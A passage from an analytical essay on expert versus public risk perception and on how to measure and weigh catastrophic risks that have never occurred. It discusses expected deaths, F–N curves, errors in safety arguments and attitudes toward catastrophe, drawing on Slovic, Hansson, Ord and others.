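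| Hard to understand | 5.23 | 4.58 | 0.45 |

Whether modified food will lead to cancer is a question of fact, and the groups' answers differed by more than a standard deviation. Their answers were closer on whether it creates worry or is hard to understand, perhaps because experts can see that other people are worried without agreeing with their reasons. The Oregon groups described hazards similarly but rated their risks differently, whereas these groups also differed in their descriptions. This suggests that belief explains a good part of the gap in their risk ratings.

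However, these answers may reflect general attitudes as well as beliefs. People who dislike modified food might agree with any bad description of it, and people who have spent their careers on gene technology might reject any such description. None of the 19 items asked for a probability or a number of deaths, questions that would have been harder to answer from a general attitude.

Part of the artifact explanation could still hold if practitioners use a strict definition of risk for the hazard they work on and a looser one for everything else. An engineer who calculates reactor risks could count only expected deaths when rating reactors, but rate pesticides the way her neighbours do. Her lower rating for reactors would still come from what she means by risk. To check, researchers could ask her to rate descriptions of several reactors with different stated probabilities and death tolls, and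 see how much weight she gave to each. Sjöberg's surveys didn't do this.

### Responsibility and other explanations

Sjöberg's nuclear research seems to support the same conclusion as his gene-technology survey. CARISMAND's *The difference in perceptions of risk between experts and non-experts* (2018) describes a 1994 study in which Sjöberg and Drottz-Sjöberg surveyed experts on nuclear waste and ionising radiation. The experts gave low ratings to every hazard connected with nuclear technology, but they rated radon, a natural radioactive gas that collects in houses, as high as the public did.

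The radon result shows that the experts weren't dismissing radiation in general. It is weaker evidence against the idea that they define risk as annual deaths. Radon causes lung cancer every year and nuclear waste has killed few people, so an expert who counted only deaths would also rate radon well above nuclear waste. A better test would use a hazard that seldom kills and lies outside the experts' field, and the gene-technology survey comes closer to this.

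Radon also shows that people don't always play down a hazard they are responsible for. Bostrom described a 1987 study by the US Environmental Protection Agency in which experts ranked indoor radon and workers' exposure to chemicals at the top of 31 environmental problems. Opinion polls from around that time ranked chemical waste and water pollution highest, and indoor air pollution, including radon, much lower. The experts therefore saw more risk than the public did in a hazard their own agency dealt with. Unlike nuclear waste, radon isn't produced by an industry, so experts can call it dangerous without criticising their own technology.

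Official responsibility doesn't seem to lower ratings by itself either. *Risk Perception by Politicians and the Public* compared local politicians responsible for health and the environment with the public and with nuclear-waste managers. On average, the politicians saw risks much as the public did and very differently from the waste managers. Conversely, most of the people Sjöberg approached as gene-technology experts worked at universities or government research institutes, so few would have managed the risks of modified food. Working in a field therefore seems to explain lower ratings better than being responsible for its risks does. People who work in a field know more about it, but they may also have chosen it because they already thought it was safe.

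A survey from Canada conflicts with Sjöberg's claim that the gap is confined to the experts' own field. Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, in *Intuitive Toxicology II*, compared 150 Canadian toxicologists with 1,506 members of the public. For 36 of the 38 hazards, the public was more likely than the toxicologists to say "high risk", and the list went well beyond chemicals to include crime, AIDS and nuclear power.

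A shared professional definition of risk could produce a gap this broad, and the toxicologists' ranking of the hazards is consistent with one. They put smoking and motor vehicle accidents far above everything else and most chemicals near the bottom, while the public ranked ozone depletion second. But the groups also differed in other ways. About 77% of the toxicologists were men, 71% had a doctorate or medical degree, and they filled in a postal questionnaire, whereas the public answered by telephone. Toxicologists who rated one hazard higher also tended to rate others higher, even hazards as different as nuclear power and street drugs (a correlation of 0.32). Some people may choose lower numbers or worry less about everything, and if such people were more common among the toxicologists, the gap would look much like one produced by a shared definition.

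### Experts with similar training

If a professional definition of risk explained low ratings, experts with the same training should give similar answers wherever they worked. The toxicology surveys allow a partial test of this. Respondents said whether they agreed that animals' reactions to chemicals reliably predict human reactions, and that evidence that a chemical causes cancer in animals makes us reasonably sure it will cause cancer in humans. The table gives the percentages who agreed, as Slovic and colleagues reported them.

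| Group | Animals predict human reactions, Canada | Cancer in animals means cancer in humans, Canada | Cancer in animals means cancer in humans, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicologists in industry | 68.2 | 42.1 | 22 |
| Toxicologists in academia | 71.7 | 58.3 | 48.9 |
| Toxicologists in government | 68.4 | 56.4 | 52.7 |
| Canadian public | 60.3 | 82.3 | – |

The Canadian toxicologists had similar confidence in animal studies in general, wherever they worked. When the question specified that a study had found cancer, agreement was 26 percentage points lower among those in industry and about 12 or 13 points lower among the others, while the public was more confident. The questions were about what a result implies, so the differences are in what people believe, and a definition of risk can't explain them.

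The American gap between industry and the other employers is large. The Canadian gap is less certain because each group contained only 37 to 60 people, which gives the 16-point difference between industry and academia a margin of error of roughly 20 points. *Evaluating chemical risks*, by Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues (1997), found that British toxicologists in industry also had more favourable attitudes to chemicals than those in academia.

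Employer bias could explain why toxicologists in industry give lower risk ratings, but so could differences in their work. In Canada, toxicologists in industry had more experience with product testing and human studies, while academics did more research on animals. Someone who has seen chemicals cause cancer in rats but not in people might reasonably doubt the next positive result in rats. Toxicologists who already thought chemicals were safe may also have been more willing to work for chemical companies. All these explanations involve what toxicologists believe, but only some suggest that their beliefs are wrong.

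Even toxicologists given the same evidence disagreed. The Canadian researchers gave respondents a summary of four animal studies of an unnamed chemical and asked how strongly each study suggested that it caused cancer. The share who agreed with the majority of the official US review panel ranged from 56% for female mice to 22% for male rats. Only eight people agreed with the panel majority on all four studies. Women, and people who saw nuclear power as a high risk to society, tended to see stronger evidence of cancer. General attitudes to risk may therefore influence the answers that the four-question procedure would count as beliefs.

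Scientists' views of nuclear risks also vary by discipline. Barke and Jenkins‐Smith (1993), in *Politics and Scientific Expertise*, surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers. Life scientists saw greater risks from nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. They also saw more environmental risk overall, so their views of nuclear power may partly reflect wider environmental concern. According to Bostrom, the survey also found that university scientists tended to see these risks as greater than scientists working as business consultants did.

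Disciplines may teach different definitions of risk, so the differences between life scientists and physicists could come from meaning or belief. But Bostrom also reported a finding from Barke that separates the two. It concerned dose-response models, which describe how harm increases with exposure. Women and younger scientists were more inclined than their colleagues to endorse a more cautious model for policy than for science. A scientist who does this thinks policy should guard against greater harm than she believes the exposure causes. A survey that asked her only for a risk rating wouldn't show whether her answer expressed her belief about the harm or her view of what policy should guard against.

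### When a lower rating is an underestimate

None of these surveys collected all four answers from both practitioners and the public. The Oregon researchers left out the probability of a disastrous year. Sjöberg measured attitudes and descriptions without asking for death tolls, and the toxicologists answered questions about evidence and exposure. None of the researchers estimated how much weight practitioners give to a disaster in their own field, so it is still unknown how much of their low ratings comes from what they mean by "risk" and how much from what they believe about the hazards.

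Some of the gap probably comes from different definitions of "risk", at least for professional risk assessors, whose ratings ignored characteristics they recognised in the hazards. For practitioners rating their own technology, beliefs about harm probably matter a good deal. The gene technologists expected much less harm from modified food than the public did, and toxicologists disagreed about what the same kind of evidence implied, so definitions alone do not explain the practitioner gap.

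Practitioners may be right when they believe a hazard is safer than the public thinks it is. In the invented example, practitioners gave disaster a score of 4 and the public gave it a 6. If the best available evidence supports a 4, the practitioners are right and the public has overestimated disaster. If it supports a 6, the practitioners have underestimated disaster, but correcting their score would raise their rating by only 0.4 if their weights stayed the same. If it supports a 3, both groups have overestimated disaster, even though the practitioners' rating is far below the public's.

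For frequent events, recorded deaths or accidents can serve as the benchmark. Fischhoff noted that when weather forecasters give a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. He wrote that experts on a new technology will not know how accurate their estimates are until they get similar feedback, which may take a long time.

Without such records, a careful risk analysis may be the best benchmark, but the analysts have to defend its assumptions. More than half of the Canadian toxicologists (53.3%) disagreed that experts can accurately estimate the health risks from chemicals in the environment. If they are right, comparing a rating with an official estimate gives only weak evidence of whether the rating is accurate or too low. The gene technologists gave modified food an average of 3.29 out of 7 for possible harms that nobody yet knows about. Nobody can check that rating against a death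 count, so it is impossible to say whether it is too low.

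## Choosing a measure of risk for a catastrophe that has never happened

Researchers can compare people's ratings of how risky motorcycles are with the number of riders who die each year. A catastrophe that has never happened has no death count, so researchers have to choose another measure of risk, and reasonable measures can rank the same two hazards in opposite orders.

In an invented example, Hazard A kills 50,000 people a year, each in a separate accident. Hazard B has never killed anyone, but every year it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people on Earth.

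| Measure | Hazard A | Hazard B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded annual deaths | 50,000 | 0 |
| Probability of any deaths in a year | almost 1 | 0.00001 |
| Expected annual deaths | 50,000 | 80,000 |
| Deaths in the worst single event | 1 | 8 billion |
| Yearly probability of an event that kills 1,000 or more | 0 | 0.00001 |
| Expected deaths with extra weight for large events | 50,000 | 7.7 million |

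A is riskier on the first two measures and B on the other four. Bostrom quoted a warning from Fischhoff's 1989 guide that the definition of risk can affect how a society divides its resources among safety measures. Here the definition could determine whether anyone spends money on B.

### Past deaths and expected deaths

B scores zero on recorded deaths, however likely or deadly it is. Waiting for more data barely helps, because about 99% of thousand-year records would contain no deaths from B.

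A clean record sets only a loose upper limit on an event's probability. If the yearly probability is $p$, the chance of $n$ years without the event is $(1-p)^n$, which falls below 5% once $p$ exceeds about $3/n$. So 75 clean years would be unlikely if the probability were above about 4% a year, but they are consistent with any lower one. Ruling out a probability above 1 in 100,000 by the same standard would take about 300,000 clean years. For B, even that record would be weak evidence, since people can only look back on a history in which B hasn't happened.

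Expected annual deaths can include an event with no history:

$$E=\sum_i p_iN_i$$

Here $N_i$ is the number of people that event $i$ would kill, and $p_i$ is the expected number of such events per year. For a rare event, $p_i$ is nearly equal to its yearly probability. A scores 50,000 × 1 = 50,000, and B scores 8 billion × 1/100,000 = 80,000.

An expert who rates hazards by past deaths would rank B last, while one who rates them by expected deaths would rank it above A. The 0.92 correlation in *Rating the Risks* is consistent with either method, so even if experts do equate risk with annual deaths, we don't know how they would rate an unprecedented catastrophe.

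A third expert might use "risk" to mean the probability of an unwanted event. *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* (Hansson, 2005) points out that engineers often use the word this way, as when a bridge-builder discusses the risk of a collapse. Such an engineer could call B a tiny risk while accepting that it would kill everyone.

### Objections to expected deaths

The philosopher Hansson had two objections to equating risk with expected value. A 1 in 1,000 chance that 1,000 people die and a 1 in 10 chance that 10 people die both have an expected toll of one death, but there can be moral reasons to regard one as more serious. Expected value also leaves out who bears the risk and who benefits. Exposing yourself to a danger to earn a fortune differs from exposing somebody else to it, even if the expected number of deaths is the same.

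He accepted that the two risks in the second case could be the same size, but argued that size alone doesn't settle whether a risk is acceptable. Expected deaths can therefore still be one input to a decision. They are also practical because they can be added together. In Hansson's example, a 1% chance of an accident that kills five people and a 2% chance of one that kills one person make a total of 0.07 expected deaths. An engineer can add up hundreds of possible accidents the same way.

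The total predicts what will happen only when there are many separate events. If A's accidents are independent, its yearly toll will fall within about 450 of 50,000 in 19 years out of 20. In any year, B will kill either nobody or everybody, and its yearly toll of 80,000 is an average over a period far longer than anyone can plan for. Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* that expected consequences can be informative for large populations and for the risk to an individual, "but not otherwise".

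That goes too far if it means ignoring expected deaths for B. The figure of 80,000 is useless as a forecast, but it gives a reason to take B seriously that a record of zero deaths does not.

### Measures that separate large accidents from small ones

An F–N curve (for frequency and number) shows how often to expect events that kill at least $N$ people:

$$F(N)=\sum_{i:\,N_i\ge N}p_i$$

For A, $F(1)$ is 50,000 a year and $F(2)$ is zero, because none of its accidents kills more than one person. For B, $F(N)$ is 0.00001 a year at every toll from 1 to 8 billion. The curves cross, so neither hazard is worse at every toll, and someone still has to decide which tolls matter most. Adding up $F(N)$ over every whole number of deaths gives expected annual deaths, but different curves can have the same total.

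*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) called the Reactor Safety Study's graphs probably the best-known curves of this kind. The study plotted deaths from air crashes, dam failures and other accidents on logarithmic scales so that accidents of very different sizes would fit on the same page.

Another approach keeps a single number but gives large events extra weight:

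$$W=\sum_i p_iN_i^{\,a}$$

With $a=1$, this is expected annual deaths. With $a=1.2$, each of A's accidents still scores 1, because 1 to any power is 1, so A's total stays at 50,000. B's becomes

$$\frac{(8\times10^9)^{1.2}}{100{,}000}\approx 7.7\text{ million}$$

B now scores about 150 times as much as A, compared with 1.6 times when $a=1$. Each increase of 0.1 in $a$ multiplies B's score by almost 10. Whether $a$ should exceed 1 is a question of values, which can't be answered with the formula.

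TheScores also depend on what counts as one event. If an analyst applied the exponent to A's total for the year instead of to each accident, A would score 50,000 to the power of 1.2, or about 435,000, and B's score would be 18 times A's instead of 150 times. Analysts who report a weighted total therefore need to state both the exponent and the unit it applies to.

### Scenarios, likelihoods and consequences

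Kaplan and Garrick thought that a single number was too small to express a risk. They defined risk as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answers form a list of scenarios $s_i$, each with a probability $p_i$ and a consequence $x_i$:

$$R=\{(s_i,p_i,x_i)\}$$

For B, the list has one entry for a year without a catastrophe, with a probability of 0.99999 and no deaths, and one for a year with a catastrophe, with a probability of 0.00001 and 8 billion deaths. Such a list is a good starting point because analysts can calculate all the numerical measures above from it. To get a risk curve, they sort the scenarios by severity and add up the probabilities, starting with the worst scenario.

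Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common phrase "risk is probability times consequence" because it equates an unlikely disaster with a likely minor accident. They preferred "probability and consequence". They also disliked the term "perceived risk", which suggests that some other, absolute risk exists. They wrote that when people try to pin down this absolute risk, it "always ends up being somebody else's perceived risk". In their example, a man whose enemies have put a rattlesnake in his mailbox sees no risk in reaching inside, but anyone who knows about the snake does. Their argument is a useful warning against treating an expert's calculation for B as the same kind of fact as a death count. Some ratings are still better than others, since the people who know about the snake have better information.

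Any list of scenarios is incomplete, and critics of the Reactor Safety Study worried about accidents its analysts hadn't thought of. Kaplan and Garrick suggested adding a category called "other" and giving it a probability based on experience. They also argued that the objection couldn't justify rejecting reactors, because an analysis of any alternative would be incomplete too.

Analysts of a technology with no accident history probably underestimate the chance of failures they haven't listed, since even people with long experience of a technology do this. Slovic and colleagues described an experiment in which students estimated how often different faults stop a car from starting. When the researchers removed three branches from the diagram of possible faults, the share that students gave to "all other problems" should have risen from about 8% to 47%, but it only doubled. Professional mechanics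 with about 15 years of experience were almost as insensitive to what was missing.

The second reply also assumes that all options could lead to roughly the same number of surprises. Hansson's example was a genetically altered earthworm that aerates soil better and would eventually replace the common one. Even if biologists had ruled out every danger they could name, releasing the worm would still be more uncertain than not releasing it. The "other" category should therefore get a higher probability for the new worm than for the old one, which Kaplan and Garrick's method allows.

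### Probabilities that come from models

Engineers can use crash statistics to estimate how often airbags fail. For a catastrophe that has never happened, they have to calculate the probability from a model. One common model is a fault tree, which traces the combinations of smaller failures that could lead to a large one and multiplies the probabilities of the failures in each combination.

Hansson gave the example of an accident that requires two safety valves to fail, each with a 1 in 500 chance of failing in a year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both valves fail is 1 in 250,000. But bad maintenance or heat from another failure could disable both. If one such common cause had a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring, the accident would be about 25 times as likely as it would be if the failures were independent.

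The Reactor Safety Study used this kind of analysis to estimate yearly odds of about 2,000,000 to 1 against the worst credible accident. John Holdren, a critic of nuclear power, thought that no theoretical argument could support probabilities so small. As Slovic and colleagues reported, he wrote in 1976 that the chance of serious errors in a safety analysis was "so big as to render meaningless the tiny computed probability of accident".

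Holdren's point has a simple mathematical form. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argued that a safety report gives only the probability of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Writing $X$ for the catastrophe and $S$ for a sound argument, the overall probability is

$$P(X)=P(X\mid S)\,P(S)+P(X\mid \text{not }S)\,P(\text{not }S)$$

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the reactor analysis is wrong, and that the true yearly probability is then 1 in 1,000. Both numbers are invented. The overall probability is

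$$0.99\times\frac{1}{2{,}000{,}000}+0.01\times\frac{1}{1{,}000}\approx\frac{1}{95{,}000}$$

This probability is about 20 times the study's figure, and about 95% of it comes from the possibility of error. But even with 3,300 prompt deaths, the accident's expected toll is only about 0.035 deaths a year.

For a catastrophe that would kill everyone, the same allowance for error changes the whole assessment. A 1% chance that the analysis is wrong, multiplied by a 1 in 1,000 probability of the catastrophe if it is wrong, gives 1 in 100,000, the probability of hazard B. Even if an analysis concluded that B was impossible, this allowance would give it 80,000 expected deaths a year. If the second probability were 1 in 10,000 instead, B would have 8,000 expected deaths and rank well below A. The ranking therefore depends on the chance that the analysis is wrong and the probability of the catastrophe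 if it is, and nobody has measured either.

### How often safety arguments fail

There is some evidence about the first of those numbers, the chance that the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cited an estimate, from a statistical model, that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get the dose wrong in roughly 1–2% of cases. Physicists predicted that the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 would produce an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but it produced 15 because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

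None of these is a sample of safety reports, so they give only a rough idea. But they make it hard to believe that a long technical argument has less than a one in a million chance of a serious error.

Ord and colleagues applied their formula to particle colliders, which some people feared could destroy the Earth, for example by producing strangelets. These are hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert everything they touched into the same kind of matter. A 1999 analysis for a collider at Brookhaven in the United States put the probability of such a disaster below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The analysis had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, far larger than the risk the analysis reported.

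The collider's safety case had a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that natural cosmic-ray collisions had not destroyed the Earth, but people would find the Earth intact whether such collisions were harmless or humanity had just been lucky. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years.

Their correction supports Ord and colleagues less than it first seems to. It put the risk from colliders below 1 in a trillion per year, lower than the earlier figure, though the two limits didn't cover exactly the same dangers. A flaw in an argument doesn't necessarily make the catastrophe more likely. The number that matters is the second unmeasured one, the probability of catastrophe if the argument fails, and retraction rates provide no information about it.

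For the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, Ord and colleagues started from a limit on expected deaths and calculated how unlikely a disaster would have to be. The destruction of the Earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive, so if society tolerated 1,000 expected deaths from running the collider, the probability of disaster would have to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. If the chance of a serious flaw in the safety report was only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given such a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without further argument.

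A physicist could reply that even if the report is mistaken, dangerous black holes could exist only if several speculative ideas about physics were true, which might well justify a figure below 0.15%. This argument is good, but it concerns the second number and needs the same scrutiny as the report.

Independent arguments are better protection than a smaller calculated probability. The main analysis of black holes, by Giddings and Mangano, argued that they would evaporate almost at once, that any that didn't would be unlikely to lose their electric charge, and that stable neutral ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see. The safety case would fail only if all three arguments failed. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano also spoke of probabilities below $10^{-40}$. A number that small adds almost nothing to the case,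 because any realistic chance of error is far larger.

Ord and colleagues acknowledged that, in general, errors can make a risk look too large as well as too small. But when a report gives a probability of one in a billion, almost any other value is higher, so doubts about the report raise the overall estimate. They also allowed for error in their own method. In one example, they raised a report's estimate from one in a billion to one in a million. Even if there were a 90% chance that this change was wrong, the best estimate would still be about one in 10 million, or 100 times the report's figure.

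### When the largest events dominate the total

Even when a hazard has an accident record, the record may not include the largest possible accidents. Suppose analysts sort a hazard's accidents into bands by number of deaths, with 1 to 9 in the first band, 10 to 99 in the second, and so on. An accident in one band kills about ten times as many people as an accident in the band below. If accidents in the higher band are also $f$ times as rare, that band contributes $10/f$ times as many expected deaths.

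With $f=100$, each band contributes a tenth as much as the one below, so small accidents cause about 90% of expected deaths and the record captures nearly all expected deaths. With $f=10$, all the bands contribute equally. With $f=3$, each band contributes more than three times as much as the one below. If there are ten bands, the top one, which includes accidents that kill billions, accounts for about 70% of expected deaths.

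Statisticians call a distribution fat-tailed when large events become rare this slowly. If $f$ is 10 or less and events can be any size, the expected value is infinite. Deaths cannot exceed the world's population, so expected deaths are finite, but they can depend almost entirely on events that nobody has seen.

They also depend heavily on $f$, which analysts have to estimate from smaller accidents. An $f$ of 4 may fit the small accidents nearly as well as an $f$ of 3, but over the nine steps from the first band to the tenth it makes the largest accidents about 13 times rarer. Ord and colleagues recommended checking whether a model correctly predicts the smaller, more common disasters. This can expose a bad model, but it can't distinguish between two models this similar. Nor does it help with a hazard like B, which has no smaller accidents to check.

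### Definitions that include uncertainty

Professional risk analysts have never agreed on one definition of risk. According to *The Words of Risk Analysis*, Kaplan told the Society for Risk Analysis in 1996 that one of its first committees had spent four years trying to define the word and given up. The committee recommended that authors choose their own definitions and explain them clearly.

Aven and colleagues, who wrote the society's later glossary, avoided the problem by separating what risk is from how to measure it. One of their seven definitions combines how uncertain an activity's consequences are with how badly they could affect things people value. They presented expected deaths and Kaplan and Garrick's list separately, as ways of describing risk. They wrote that none of these descriptions is risk itself, and that people can always question whether a description suits the situation.

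One description of risk in the glossary has three parts, $(C',Q,K)$. $C'$ is the specified consequences, and $Q$ is a measure of uncertainty about them, usually a probability. $K$ is the knowledge behind both, including a judgement of its strength. Suppose astronomers used a long record of craters to estimate a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of some disaster, and a panel gave the same figure for an untested technology after an afternoon's discussion. If both disasters would kill the same number of people, the expected deaths are equal, but $K$ is much weaker for the technology. New evidence could easily change the panel's figure by a factor of 100.

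Kaplan and Garrick similarly thought that one risk curve was not enough, and that analysts needed a family of curves to express their uncertainty about the right one. But such a family can give false reassurance if the analysts are too confident. In experiments that Slovic and colleagues described, people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true value, but 20–50% of the true values fell outside. The Reactor Safety Study had used the same procedure to set its margins of error for a core melt.

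Some critics think that analysts shouldn't give a probability when they know so little. Hansson used the term "tuxedo syndrome" for treating decisions about technology like bets at a roulette table, where the odds are known. He thought these decisions were more like entering an unexplored jungle. According to *On how to conceptualise and describe risk*, Stirling (2007) called it irrational and unscientific to use risk assessment without strong knowledge of the probabilities and outcomes. Kaplan and Garrick argued instead that a probability expresses how confident someone is, so people with too little data have to use one.

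The two sides disagree less than they seem to. If an analyst says "1 in 100,000, but this is a guess and could be wrong by a factor of 100 either way", readers are much less likely to mistake the number for a precisely known probability, like the odds on a roulette wheel. Without a number, people still have to decide, and they will use a probability they haven't stated.

These definitions also affect how to read a gap between experts and laypeople. Someone who rates an untested technology as very risky because nobody understands it may be counting uncertainty as part of risk, as the society's glossary does, rather than holding mistaken beliefs about deaths. It is unclear how many laypeople do this, since respondents in Fox-Glassman and Weber's replication rated risks higher when they thought people understood them better.

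### Matching the measure to the decision

Expected annual deaths are the most useful single number for ranking hazards, provided that analysts give a range for any probability that comes from a model. If hazard A kills 50,000 people a year and hazard B, which has never happened, would kill 8 billion, B ranks above A when its yearly probability is higher than 1 in 160,000. If the plausible range for that probability runs from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000, B's expected annual deaths run from 800 to 8 million, and the evidence is not enough to tell which hazard is worse. Ranking by recorded deaths would put B last and hide this uncertainty.

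For design limits, an F–N curve is better because a regulator can set a different maximum frequency for each size of accident. A rule might allow accidents that kill at least 1,000 people no more than once in 10 million years. B would exceed that limit by a factor of 100, but A would meet it because each of its accidents kills one person, so the regulator would also need a limit on total deaths. A calculated frequency that meets the limit may still be wrong. NASA aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure on the Space Shuttle, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) cites these figures from the investigation into the 1986 Challenger disaster.

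When people dispute the probability, they can ask how low it would have to be to change the decision. Suppose a programme to prevent B would cost as much as saving 1,000 people a year from A. Judged by expected deaths, the programme is worth the money if B's yearly probability is above 1 in 8 million. Someone who puts that probability at 1 in 1,000 and someone who puts it at 1 in a million can therefore agree on the programme. Price concluded from this kind of reasoning that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

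Taken literally, the principle might forbid almost anything, because anyone can claim that an action has a tiny chance of killing everyone. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Price replied that decision-makers have to rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern, and that the probabilities claimed for his own example, artificial intelligence, were far from tiny. Ord and colleagues argued that dropping a pencil, for example, has no plausible way of destroying the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy it, and the two possibilities cancel out.

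Excessive caution also has costs. In 1969 the journal *Nature* printed a letter warning that polywater, a supposed new form of water, might convert all the natural water on Earth and end life. Hansson noted that if scientists had heeded the warning and stopped their experiments, they might never have found out that polywater doesn't exist. He suggested taking an unknown danger more seriously when:

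- one option is much more uncertain than the other
- the technology is really new
- its effects have no clear limit in space or time
- it interferes with a complex system, such as the atmosphere, that may not recover

These are rough guides, and polywater would have met most of them.

People being told about a risk need to know what could happen, how likely it is, how many would die and how good the evidence is. Slovic and colleagues recommended including the probability and size of extreme losses, which summary figures such as averages hide. They also warned that a full list of what could go wrong can backfire. An engineer who explains why each way buried nuclear waste could escape is improbable may leave the audience thinking only that there are more ways than they had realised.

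## Deciding whether catastrophe, dread and irreversibility deserve extra weight

An analyst who raises the number of deaths to a power above 1 is making a value judgement that one large accident is worse than several smaller ones with the same total deaths. Lay risk ratings don't reliably show how much extra weight to use, because they can reflect factual errors as well as values, and a government has reason to respect only the values.

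One way to tell values from mistakes is to ask whether people would keep a preference after seeing the facts and its consequences. *The Laws of Fear* (Sunstein, 2001) describes a preference that would probably fail this test. People will pay more for flight insurance against terrorism than for flight insurance against all causes, although the second policy covers terrorism too. Few people who noticed this would defend it as a value. Catastrophe, dread and irreversibility are harder cases, and the arguments for giving them weight differ.

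### One accident that kills 1,000 people

Suppose 1,000 people die in one town in an afternoon. The town may lose most of its doctors and teachers, and the neighbours who would look after the bereaved are grieving themselves. If the same number die one at a time across a country, nearly every town keeps working. Institutions are also vulnerable to losing several people at once. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) gives the example of the US President and Vice President, who travel separately so that one crash can't kill them both.

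However, deaths that happen together don't always do more harm. Rheinberger and Treich also quote a case from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a family of four must fly and one of the four available aircraft is defective. If the defective plane is sure to crash, the expected toll is one death whatever they do. If they each take a different plane, one will certainly die and three will grieve. If they fly together, there is a 1 in 4 chance that all four die, but none will live without the others. Schelling thought that society should encourage the family to take the same plane.

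A large accident can also change what people expect to happen next. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, examined models in which an accident's societal impact depends on the number of deaths raised to a power. They drew on several empirical studies and concluded that no function of the number of deaths could model this impact adequately, partly because accidents signal future trouble. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania killed nobody, so these models give it an impact of zero. Yet it led to stricter regulation, greater opposition to nuclear power and reduced operation of reactors worldwide.

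It is less clear how much of that cost a regulator should count in advance. An accident may reveal an existing danger in other reactors, and that warning may save lives if engineers fix the fault. A public overreaction also has real costs, but better information might prevent them more cheaply than another safety system would.

All this favours estimating the additional harms directly. If the disruption in the town is as bad as another 300 deaths, the accident counts as 1,300 deaths. Raising the 1,000 deaths to the power of 1.2 would count it as about 4,000, and the result would be the same if the dead were 1,000 strangers from different countries on a ship.

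### The conflict with equal risks

Giving large accidents extra weight can also conflict with fairness. Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, proved that anyone who judges outcomes only by the number of deaths, and prefers to spread risk equally, must be risk-prone about that number. This means they must prefer an uncertain death toll to a fixed one with the same expected value.

If two people have independent chances $p_1$ and $p_2$ of dying, the chance that both die is $p_1p_2$. For a given total risk, $p_1 + p_2$, this chance is highest when $p_1$ and $p_2$ are equal.

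| Individual risks | Neither dies | One dies | Both die | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 10% | 81% | 18% | 1% | 0.2 |
| 5% and 15% | 80.75% | 18.5% | 0.75% | 0.2 |

Equalising the risks makes both extremes more likely, by 0.25 percentage points each. If $D(N)$ is the harm from $N$ deaths, the expected harm changes by

$$0.0025\,[D(0)-2D(1)+D(2)]$$

With $D(N)=N^a$, this becomes $0.0025(2^a-2)$, which is negative only when $a$ is below 1. An analyst who sets $a$ above 1 out of aversion to disasters therefore also chooses, perhaps without noticing, to expose one person to three times the risk of the other.

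This is a good argument against using one exponent to represent every value. It doesn't show that aversion to catastrophe is mistaken, because a government could assess fairness separately, from each person's risk, and decide how to weigh it against avoiding catastrophe. Rheinberger and Treich point out that the proof assumes independent risks. The conflict doesn't arise for a disaster that would kill everyone at once, since everyone faces the same risk.

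### What people choose when asked directly

If the public wanted catastrophes to get extra weight, people should be catastrophe-averse when researchers offer them a direct choice. This means that, of two options with the same expected deaths, they prefer the one with less spread in the possible death tolls. Rheinberger and Treich's review has 19 entries for choices involving lives. Thirteen show a preference for more spread, three show catastrophe aversion and three are mixed. The table gives some of the study designs.

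| Choice | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether 25–30 deaths in one London Underground accident are worse than 25–30 in separate accidents | 222 people | 20% said the single accident was worse |
| Reduce accidents that kill one person, or accidents that kill 300 | Several hundred students | More than 70% chose accidents that kill one |
| Sacrifice one unidentified person in 100, or give each an independent 1% risk of death | 118 people | 100 accepted the sacrifice |
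| A later version of the same choice | 53 people | 42 preferred the independent risks |
| Give 100 islanders equal doses of a scarce serum, or give it all to half of them | 53 people | 52 chose equal doses |
| Reduce small or large road accidents, in Sweden | Public administrators | About 40% chose each, and 20% had no preference |

In *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety*, Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995) asked people how to spend a fixed safety budget, and only 23% wanted to spend it on preventing large accidents. People still valued safety on the Underground substantially more than safety on the roads, but this premium came entirely from concerns about control, voluntariness and responsibility, not from the possibility of a large accident.

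Some of the other results are weaker evidence than they look. Hammerton and colleagues (1982) described their sacrifice experiment in a reply to Keeney, also titled *Equity and Public Risk*, and took the result as evidence of catastrophe aversion. But with 100 independent risks of 1%, the chance of two or more deaths is only about 26%, and large tolls are extremely unlikely. The respondents may have disliked uncertainty, or wanted to save 99 people for certain, without having any view about disasters.

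The serum experiment has a similar problem on the other side. Equal doses gave everyone a 10% risk, while the alternative gave half the islanders a 5% risk and the other half 15%. Both options had 10 expected deaths, with standard deviations of about 3.00 and 2.96 respectively. That difference in spread is too small for anyone to care much about. Respondents' choices almost perfectly matched their judgements of which option was fairer, so they were probably choosing based on fairness.

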